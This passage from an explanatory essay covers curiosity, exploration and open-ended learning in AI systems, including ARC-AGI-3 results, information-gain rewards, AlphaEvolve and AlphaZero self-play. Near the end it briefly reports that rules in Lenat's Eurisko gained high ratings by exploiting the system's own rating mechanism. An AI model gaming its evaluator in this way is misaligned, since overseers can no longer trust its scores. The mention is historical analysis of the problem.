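A harness is the software that passes screens to the model and its actions back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. Under the Standard harness, the main thing Astra lacked was apparently memory of its earlier thinking.

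OpenAI had made a similar point in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning and condense old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 7.8% without these settings and 38.3% with them. The rise is nearly fivefold, more than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

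Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. More reasoning also made it more efficient, raising its score under the Standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

Only part of this improvement is in exploring. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports a side experiment, separate from its own benchmark, with five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although its preview version had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 itself. Clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently, and the copies weren't exact, but the result suggests that early models had trouble with the visual side of the games as well as with discovering the rules.

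Familiarity may also have helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, fit this explanation but don't prove it. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

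Liew (2026) reports in *Explore Before You Solve* that trivial strategies, such as taking one blind action or pressing the same key up to 200 times, work on all 25 public games. Astra's scores come from a separate set that isn't public. ARC Prize also requires every level after the first to withstand a million steps of random play, so these strategies may not work far into a game.

The benchmark also penalises curiosity in the strict sense, because an agent that kept experimenting after it understood a game well enough to win would lose points for the extra actions. Astra's result shows that a model can explore very efficiently when it has a goal to discover, with no curiosity reward during play. It provides little evidence about what the model would investigate if there were nothing to win.

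### Where the exploring could come from

All of these agents went through reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict text. A model rewarded for finishing long jobs with tools could learn to look around, try things and take notes, and could keep doing so on an island with no job to finish. These habits could equally come from pretraining, since the corpus contains many descriptions of people exploring, playing and doing experiments.

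Cloos and colleagues argue that their agents weren't just replaying memorized examples, because they learned facts about a new world and used them later. That's a good argument about how the agents learned, but it doesn't explain why they explored.

A more direct test would put the same model on the island after pretraining alone and again after each later stage of training. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model that has only been pretrained may not use the controls well enough to show what it would otherwise do. The AppWorld comparison is a partial substitute, since it shows that later training can change how readily a model investigates what it finds, but it doesn't show where that readiness came from.

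If the agents learned to explore from text, or from rewards for completing tasks, they are evidence against the claim that skilled exploration requires a curiosity reward. But researchers have proposed curiosity bonuses for training language models, and none of these experiments shows which rewards the companies used in training.

### Five conditions for a curious agent

By the standard that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, exploring isn't enough to make an agent curious. They distinguish between varying what a fixed model reads and does, and improving a model of the environment. They also suggest a behavioural test for each of their first four conditions:

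1. Predicting the environment's responses: researchers ask the agent for a prediction before each action and score it.
2. Improving the predictions through interaction: the agent's errors on new cases should fall further than those of an agent that didn't get the observations.
3. Acting to learn: between two actions of similar value to the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should vanish when researchers remove the intrinsic signal.
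4. Keeping the improvement beyond the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can read at once: it should survive clearing the conversation, but not clearing the stored memory as well.
5. Choosing what to predict, which applies only in open-ended settings and comes without a test.

Language models learn in context without any change to their weights. Their predictions improve as a session goes on, in some settings roughly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner's would. This improvement looks like compression progress.

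Amayuelas and colleagues largely grant that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions. But they argue that it fails the third, because the task and the accumulated text drive the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't choose actions for what it would learn from them. They say it also fails the fourth, because the model loses what it learned when the observations drop out of its context. They think better prompts or different sampling can't fix either failure.

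The island agents come close to passing the test for the fourth condition. Their skills survived every hourly reset, and particular skills disappeared when the researchers erased the notes they depended on. The test is about predictions rather than skills, but the two are closely related here. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that stored memory could meet their conditions, but they expect it to be limited because the model must still read its notes through a bounded context.

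The third condition is harder to judge. The agent that threw a cube while falling seems to have chosen the throw for what it would reveal. But nobody measured whether the agents generally prefer informative actions, and they have no separate curiosity signal that a researcher could switch off. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, which seems right here.

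Their emphasis on fixed weights is less convincing. Every learning program is a fixed set of instructions applied to a growing record of data, and a network with fixed weights can also carry out a learning procedure on what it reads. Lampinen and colleagues' causal agents did this when they discovered a new link by experiment. WorldLLM, one of the paper's own examples of an agent that meets the first four conditions, doesn't change its language model's weights either. It keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions with a curiosity reward. It differs from an ordinary agent in how it chooses what to do, so the argument depends mostly on the third condition.

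### Rewards from an in-context learner

To train an agent that meets the third condition, researchers need to measure how much it learns from each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether a frozen in-context learner's prediction errors alone could measure this. They proved that no reward computed from finitely many of the learner's predictions is an unbiased estimate of the information gain in every environment.

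Two coins illustrate the idea of the proof. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. An ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip of either coin, but that flip yields no information about the fair coin and one bit about the other. Predictions about a second flip would distinguish these two coins, but another pair of possibilities would have the same predictions for both flips and still differ in information gain. Such a pair exists however many predictions the reward uses.

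The best practical reward they found measures how much an observation helps with everything that comes later:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\left[\log p(o_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log p(o_{t'} \mid h_{t'\setminus t})\right]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the history with observation $o_t$ hidden. With actions left out of the notation, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = I(o_t;\theta \mid h_t) + I(o_t;o_{t+1} \mid \theta,h_t) - I(o_t;\theta \mid h_t,o_{t+1:T})$$

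The first term is the information gain. The middle term rewards an observation for revealing the current situation, even when it reveals nothing about how the environment works. The last term subtracts what the observation reveals about the environment that later observations don't. Unlike the middle term, it shrinks to zero as the episode gets longer.

A maze could have a booth that sends the agent to one of nine rooms at random, where it stays for the next step. Even if the agent already knows exactly how the booth works, seeing which room it has landed in makes the next observation predictable, which gives it $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits of reward every time. An agent trained on this reward could use the booth forever, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching the noisy television.

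The problem disappears when each result depends only on the agent's action and the unknown facts, not on the situation left by the previous action. Many sequences of separate experiments meet this condition. In these settings, the new reward never exceeds the information gain on average, and it approaches the information gain as more experiments follow.

Ordinary learning progress also becomes measurable in these settings, because the in-context learner can predict the same experiment again with the first result in its context. The reward is the improvement in its prediction. On average, this reward is never lower than the information gain. The two converge as the agent learns the environment, but by then there is little information left to gain.

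Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards on three problems of this kind. In one, an agent had to learn an unknown function by measuring it at points of its choice, some much noisier than others. Agents trained on either reward did as well as agents rewarded directly for how well they had learned the function. Agents rewarded for prediction error sought out the noisy points and did worse than choosing points at random. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, prediction error worked well until the researchers made some of the feedback random, after which it did worse than random guessing. The third problem, discovering how potions transform stones, gave a similar result.

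The in-context learners in these experiments were small networks trained on simulated episodes of each problem, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with a large language model, whose probabilities are often less reliable. The island would be even harder, because cubes stay where the agent leaves them until the next reset.

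## Whether a model trained on a fixed dataset can be an open-ended learner

Researchers wanted curiosity to keep a learner learning after it had mastered its first problems. They call a process open-ended if it never runs out of new things to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) defined this formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* and argued that language models don't meet the definition because they learn from a fixed body of data. Their conclusion is right for a network's weights alone, but not for every larger system that contains the network.

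### Novel and learnable

Suppose a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers or game-playing programs. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be her loss on artifact $T$ when she has studied only the first $t$. The system is novel to her if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is a still later artifact $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

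In other words, whenever she stops studying, something even less predictable lies ahead. The system is learnable if, for every $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that studying more of the past always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable to her.

In an endless textbook, each chapter could introduce one new idea and use all the earlier ones. If the loss on a chapter is the number of unfamiliar ideas in it, a reader who has finished chapter $t$ has a loss of $T-t$ on a later chapter $T$. This loss grows with $T$ and shrinks as she reads, so the textbook is open-ended for her.

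A television that shows a white frame 90% of the time and a black frame otherwise is learnable but not novel. The observer's expected loss falls from 1 bit per frame to about 0.47 as she learns the proportions. But if she stops learning after ten frames, frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 11. Hughes and colleagues say that a noisy television loses its novelty once the observer has learned its probabilities, but by their own formula it was never novel, because every frame comes from the same distribution.

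Learnability fails in the imagined case of a remote control that keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new distribution, because past channels don't help predict the next. A simpler example is a program that prints $T$ random bits at step $T$. Its outputs become harder to predict as $T$ grows, and studying earlier ones never helps.

| System | Expected loss on artifact $T$ after studying $t$ | Novel | Learnable |
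|---|---|---|---|
| Television with fixed probabilities | Falls toward 0.47 bits as $t$ grows, same for every $T$ | No | Yes |
| Growing strings of random bits | $T$ bits | Yes | No |
| Endless textbook | $T-t$ unfamiliar ideas | Yes | Yes |

The answer depends on who the observer is and how long they watch. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse, and already familiar to an alien who knows far more about flight. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if its output stays novel and learnable to the observer only up to some time limit. They put that limit at about a month for one agent trained in generated environments, because its new abilities began to level off after that.

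The definition of open-endedness covers only what a system produces, so an endless textbook meets it even though a textbook learns nothing. To be an open-ended learner, a system must also keep learning.

### The argument about fixed data

Hughes and colleagues reason that the distribution of a model's training data must be learnable, since the model learned it. An observer who also learned it would eventually be surprised only by randomness, which doesn't count as novelty. The model is therefore not open-ended for any observer who can learn that distribution.

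A simpler argument applies to frozen weights, whatever the observer's abilities. If the model receives the same prompt repeatedly, with its context cleared each time, its answers are independent draws from one distribution, like the frames on the television. An observer who stops after the first answer has no reason to find the millionth harder to predict than the second, so the outputs fail the novelty condition even if she never comes close to learning the distribution.

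Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset sufficient for superhuman intelligence could exist, since any such system will have learned from some total body of data. But they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because what is novel and learnable depends on what the system has already produced and what the observer now believes. Written records also rarely preserve the whole process by which an idea developed.

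In 2024, some researchers expected progress from scaling up passive training alone to level off soon. Models have improved a great deal since then, but developers have also made much more use of reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't settle whether they were right.

### Three replies

Defenders of language models can point out that no human could learn the whole training corpus. Hughes and colleagues consider a person reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order. Wikipedia is open-ended for her at first, because she keeps finding harder articles and the earlier ones help her understand them. Eventually her memory fills up and she starts to forget what she has read. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, her earlier reading no longer helps her with the chain rule, and learnability fails. If she reads only about elliptic curve cryptography, she will reach the point of understanding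 every article much sooner, and novelty will fail.

This reply establishes only finite open-endedness, and it depends on someone choosing the order of the articles, as a person questioning a chatbot chooses what to ask next. Articles drawn independently at random would fail the novelty condition for the same reason the television does.

A better argument for open-ended learning from a fixed dataset is that a model can recombine what it has learned into an unlimited number of new things. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) build a theory on this idea, starting with a finite set $P$ of primitives, such as comparing two things or retrieving the nearest match, and a set $C$ of rules for combining them. Everything the rules can build from the primitives forms the closure $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$, which can be infinite even though $P$ is small. They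 define open-endedness as the capacity to search this space.

An unlimited supply of new outputs isn't enough for open-endedness. A program that counts upward never repeats a number, but anyone who spots the rule can predict all of them. But knowing the pieces and the rules doesn't always make the results predictable. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and in principle they determine the best move in every position, yet players have kept learning from good games for centuries. Observers with limited computing power can be surprised by the consequences of things they already know. The original argument about fixed data is therefore weaker than it seems, because a model can learn a distribution without working out everything that follows from it.

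A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives some probability to every one of the roughly $10^{4{,}700}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of these texts are worthless, so the difficulty is finding the valuable ones. To make progress, the search has to build on its earlier successes, which independent samples from a model with frozen weights can't do.

In-context learning lets the model build on earlier results. If it reads its own earlier outputs, or the results of its actions, its next output depends on them, so the draws are no longer independent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not hold in this case. They suggest that a model could use its context to recombine concepts in an open-ended way if the results were checked against some external measure of validity.

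A model whose context contains only its own text can work out consequences of what it knows, but it gets no new evidence about the world. Tools and experiments can provide some. The context window is also limited, so over a long period the model needs somewhere else to store what it finds.

### What counts as the learner

People who disagree about open-endedness are often talking about different learners. The learner could be the weights alone, which stop changing when training ends. It could be the model together with its memory, meaning its context and any notes it can reread, as with the island agents and their text files. Or it could be the model in a loop with a verifier, a procedure outside the model that tests each result and helps determine what the loop keeps.

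The verifier matters because a memory can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. When the island agent dismissed jumping, a program that measured the agent's height after each attempt might have caught the error, but someone would have had to decide that height was worth measuring.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and selection. A sampler puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, along with their scores. Language models propose changes to the code. An evaluator runs and scores the changed program, which is then added to the database with its score. The database keeps a varied collection as well as the best performers, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. This variety partly substitutes for a curiosity reward, although the designers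 built it in.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer instead of programs that produce one directly. Each program started with the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this helps because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, but a single call can produce a search program that tests millions of candidates with little compute.

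AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied repeatedly. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

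Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also found faster code for one operation used in training Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but fell short of the existing record on some. It did best when small changes to a solution changed the score gradually. The researchers acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have found some of the improvements.

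### What people supplied

People chose the problems AlphaEvolve worked on, and most of the open problems on which it made mathematical discoveries came from Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, who also advised on how to formulate them. The user writes the evaluator and supplies a starting program, often with background reading or advice. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* specifies that this program should already work correctly. A simple starting program was enough for most matrix sizes, but for some the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

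Accounts differ on how long it takes to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts could be true, since many mathematical problems come with an obvious score. When people have to invent the score, doing so may be a large part of the discovery.

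The database grows during an AlphaEvolve run, but the language models' weights don't change. Novikov and colleagues tested the database's contribution by giving the models the same starting program every time. Performance dropped substantially on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. The evaluator still scored programs in this test, which suggests that the search needed a record of its earlier successes as well as a verifier. Novikov and colleagues describe training future models on what AlphaEvolve achieves as a natural next step.

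The approach also works outside Google's implementation. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Inventing concepts and judging them

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that loops of this kind remain far from open-ended intelligence and lack two abilities. The first is to invent and keep new basic concepts, as people once invented number, entropy and the gene. The second is to judge whether a new concept is worth keeping when no existing test can measure its value. They call these missing abilities the vocabulary gap and the verifier gap.

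Next-token prediction rewards abstraction only indirectly, when a concept improves the model's predictions. The loss doesn't directly reward the model for noticing that its concepts are inadequate, introducing a better one and saving it for later. According to Cao and Yang, ordinary text doesn't help much either, because most of it uses established concepts without showing how anyone invented them.

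They propose a test for a new concept $\pi$ over a family of tasks $F$. Let $L(\pi)$ be the length of its definition, and let $L^B_{\text{old}}(f)$ and $L^B_{\text{new}}(f)$ be the lengths of the shortest solutions to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find without and with the concept. The concept must repay its cost:

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f\in F} L^B_{\text{new}}(f) < \sum_{f\in F} L^B_{\text{old}}(f)$$

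It must also make some tasks solvable within the budget that weren't before. For example, a 50-bit definition that saves 5 bits on each of 20 tasks saves 100 bits in total, twice its own length.

The two requirements don't work together as written. Cao and Yang count the length as infinite when the search finds no solution to a task, and the second requirement guarantees at least one such task, so the right-hand side is always infinite. A new concept that makes every task solvable therefore passes however long its definition is, while any other concept fails because the left-hand side is infinite too. Restricting the sums to tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

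A concept is harder to judge when its benefits lie in the future. Entropy proved useful through theories and technologies that didn't exist when physicists introduced it, so no evaluator written beforehand could have scored it properly. Cao and Yang think that a reward for compression progress comes closest to what is needed, because it encourages better ways of describing experience. But it measures progress on the experience the agent already has, not whether a concept will matter for questions that nobody can yet state. If they are right, adding a curiosity reward to a language model wouldn't close the verifier gap.

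Some researchers rank systems from L0 to L3. AlphaEvolve is at L1 because it improves its answers in a loop but works with a fixed language and evaluator. DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, is at L2. L3 would require a system to revise both its concepts and its standards, and the researchers know of no general system that clearly does so.

### Is a new concept more than a recombination?

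Momennejad and Raileanu published the opposing view a month earlier. They argue that if a small set of primitives and rules can generate an unbounded range of solutions, a system might never need anything from outside that range. Cao and Yang object that a system must already have the units before it can combine them. The two positions overlap, because Momennejad and Raileanu also want systems to discover new primitives, and they propose training models to predict the next primitive operation instead of the next token.

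Inventing a concept is also hard to distinguish from combining old ones. A mathematician can define an eigenvalue entirely in terms of matrices, vectors and multiplication, so anything said with the new word could already be said without it. The word makes some ideas shorter to state and some proofs easier to find, which is what the test proposed by Cao and Yang measures. The vocabulary gap may therefore come down to how efficiently a system searches and what it remembers, both of which engineers can improve step by step.

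Cao and Yang are right about what next-token prediction directly rewards, but training often produces abilities that aren't directly rewarded. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment through imitation alone, and GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inventing a shorthand is a much smaller step than inventing the concept of number, and a shorthand that exists only in the context is lost when the context is gone. Still, a model could write a useful definition into its notes and reuse it. Cao and Yang's paper offers a conceptual argument on this point but no experiment.

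The verifier gap looks harder to close. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could revise its own rules, including those for judging which rules were useful. Some rules gained high ratings by exploiting the rating system. A fixed external evaluator prevents that failure, but it limits the search to what its designers thought to measure.

### Which candidates are open-ended learners

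The weights alone are not an open-ended learner in any of these senses. They stop changing when training ends, and outputs sampled independently from them do not become more novel over time. A person may keep learning from the model for years, but she chooses the questions.

A model with memory can keep learning after training, so it can be an open-ended learner in a modest sense. How long it keeps learning depends on its storage and on how much there is to discover in its surroundings. An island with twelve cubes offers far less to discover than a laboratory.

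A model in a loop with a verifier can plausibly satisfy Hughes and colleagues' definition for a limited time. AlphaEvolve found constructions that mathematicians had missed, and two of its results inspired new papers by Tao, so at least one expert observer could learn from them. This evidence is informal because it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict the next result. Improvements on any single problem must end once the search reaches the best possible answer. To continue, AlphaEvolve needs new problems and evaluators, which people have supplied. It doesn't reach L3 because it can't revise the standard it uses to judge its results.

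If the system includes the people who supply problems and retrain the models, it could remain open-ended for much longer. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that developers periodically retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people. A model trained on a fixed dataset can therefore be part of an open-ended learner, as long as something outside its weights keeps supplying new problems and a way to check the answers.

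## Self-play in AlphaZero and in hide-and-seek

In a competitive game, the opponent creates new problems and the rules determine whether the learner's solutions work. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the problems get harder as the learner improves. Programs trained this way, without a curiosity reward, became far stronger than any human at Go and beat the best existing programs at chess and shogi. However, some of them lose to tricks that a human novice can learn to avoid.

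### AlphaZero's training loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and each improves the other. The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights $\theta$ start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, described the loop that makes them useful:

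1. The program searches from the current position by running many simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position the search hasn't evaluated yet, gets $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ for it from the network, and uses $v$ to update the estimates for the moves that led there.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each available move, turns the counts into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and draws its move from them.
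3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the outcome $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that $v$ moves closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The next games use the new weights.

The loss for each position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third penalises large weights, and $c$ sets the strength of that penalty.

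Suppose the network gives a good sacrifice a probability of 0.2. The search finds that the sacrifice tends to win and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 0.75, so the network learns to give it a higher probability, and the next search can start from a better guess. Game results correct the network's errors, because a bad move that the network rated highly will lose games and lower $v$.

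### Exploration without a reward

At each position in a simulation, the search chooses the move that maximises a sum of two terms. In its usual form, the rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after move $a$ from position $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move from there, and $k$ sets the size of the bonus. A move gets a large bonus if the network gives it a high probability but the search has rarely tried it.

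For example, take $k=1$ and a position with 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, so it scores $0.1 + 0.5 \times 10/81 \approx 0.16$. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0, so it scores $0 + 0.1 \times 10/5 = 0.2$. The search tries B next, although B has a lower probability and average value. If two more visits leave B's average at 0, its score falls to about 0.14 and the search goes back to A.

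This rule would still neglect a good move to which the network gives almost no probability. During training, the program therefore mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the search, which is the current board position. The noise has a quarter of the weight and comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing a random set of probabilities. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives the distribution's parameter as 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. The parameter is smaller for games with more legal moves so that the noise favours a few moves instead of spreading thinly over hundreds. The same paper reports 800 simulations per move.

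So AlphaZero explores, but it gets no reward for exploring. The bonus only decides where the search looks next, and the result that the network learns to predict is still a win, a draw or a loss. A curiosity reward changes what the agent is trying to achieve, which is why agents trained with one could end up jumping back and forth over a skull. In AlphaZero, an unusual move that loses counts as a loss like any other. (The bonus does leave a trace in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, because $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ comes from visit counts, but it never changes who won.)

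The bonus depends on how often the current search has tried a move, not on how often the position has come up in training, so it also differs from a measure of novelty. A position that has come up in a million training games can get the same bonus as one that has never come up.

### Results in three games

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for all three games but trained a separate network for each. In the matches, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

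| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, a 2016 world-champion program | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 world-champion program | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, after three days of training | Won 61% |

The training hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games in parallel. According to the 2017 paper, AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

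AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so their computing power can't be compared exactly. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

AlphaZero discovered the common human chess openings without seeing a human game, and played them often during training. In shogi it adopted one of the two most popular openings and rarely played the other. People had found these openings over centuries, so self-play evidently covered much of what human players had thought worth exploring.

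Each AlphaZero network, however, plays only the game it was trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, stresses that a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well. Like training agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, AlphaZero is therefore a general method that produces narrow systems.

### Why an equal opponent sets the right difficulty

The result of a game is informative only if the players couldn't have predicted it. If a beginner and a champion play only each other, the champion wins every game, and both can learn almost nothing from the results.

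In a game without draws, where a player wins with probability $P$, the uncertainty about the result in bits is

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, turn a rating gap $d$ into a probability of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Elo gap | Stronger player wins | Bits per result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.80 |
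| 400 | 91% | 0.44 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 |

A copy of the learner is always at the top of this table, because the two are evenly matched whether they play randomly or at a superhuman level. The difficulty rises with the learner's skill without anyone setting it, and the program doesn't have to measure its own progress, as the robots of Oudeyer and colleagues do. Pairing the learner with a copy of itself therefore creates an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that adjusts to the learner.

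A player can learn at most one bit from the result of a game, and often learns less. If two players settle every game by tossing a coin, each result still carries one bit, but all of it is noise. Prediction error and information gain differ in the same way. The rules of chess and Go involve no chance, but AlphaZero chooses its training moves partly at random, so luck affects some of its results too.

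Draws can also reduce the information in each result. If two equal players draw 98% of their games and split the rest, each result carries only about 0.16 bits. Very strong, evenly matched chess programs may therefore learn little from the score alone. AlphaZero also learns from its search, which produces a target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for every move. A game of 80 moves yields 80 of these targets and one result.

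### What people supplied

AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but its designers built in a good deal of knowledge, which the 2017 paper lists. The most important item is perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each imagined move, to recognise when a game is over, and to score it. The rules therefore serve as an exact simulator of the game, which a robot or a scientist lacks for the physical world. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model to search with, but it still trained on games that a simulator ran and scored.

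The games also have a clear result, so the verifier takes little compute and is always right. Checking who won a chess game doesn't require judging how good the game was. Long games were settled too, because the designers declared a draw in chess and shogi after a maximum number of moves and scored Go by a standard set of rules.

AlphaZero could restart the game as often as needed and undo the moves it tried, whereas an agent with a body cannot undo its actions. It reset the board for 44 million chess games, and before every move its search tried hundreds of continuations and then undid them.

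In a suitable game, self-play does much of what researchers wanted from curiosity. The opponent keeps posing new, harder problems, and the search finds moves worth learning. But people had to choose a game deep enough for this to continue, because two copies of a program playing noughts and crosses would soon draw every game and learn nothing more.

### Strategies that go in circles

A learner can beat its latest opponent every time without getting better at the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing a copy of itself that plays rock will switch to paper. The next copy plays paper, so the learner switches to scissors, and then back to rock.

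Real-time strategy games such as StarCraft II, in which players build economies and armies, contain many cycles of this kind. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues found that agents trained by plain self-play learned quickly but tended to forget how to beat their own earlier versions. One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its past versions equally. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mixture of strategies converges in theory to one that no opponent can exploit. In practice, the agent wastes most of its time playing old versions that it already beats almost every time.

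AlphaStar's training selected past opponents by how hard they were to beat. If the learner beats an opponent with probability $x$, that opponent's share of the games is proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest opponents. An alternative weighting, $x(1-x)$, favours opponents near the learner's own level. The table shows how each weighting would divide the games among three past opponents, with $p=1$.

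| Learner's win rate $x$ | Share of games under $1-x$ | Share of games under $x(1-x)$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 35% | 71% |
| 10% | 64% | 26% |

AlphaStar's main agents normally used the first weighting, so that they would keep facing a rare strategy that beat them until they could handle it. Struggling agents used $x(1-x)$, which is highest for an even match, as is the number of bits of information in the result.

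DeepMind also trained agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses. The full group, which Vinyals and colleagues call a league, had three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters trained to beat the main agents, and the other six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The program periodically reset exploiters to an earlier state so that they would try different strategies. An exploiter only needs to find a weakness, so its strategy can be useless against other opponents.

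After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official online service. Its newest agents largely dominated the older ones, which suggests that the league wasn't just cycling through the same strategies. However, the online games were anonymous, so they didn't test how AlphaStar would fare against people who studied it and played it repeatedly.

The league dealt with the cycles, but its agents didn't discover StarCraft's strategies from scratch. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. Learning to use aircraft well takes thousands of well-chosen steps, which random variation is extremely unlikely to produce.

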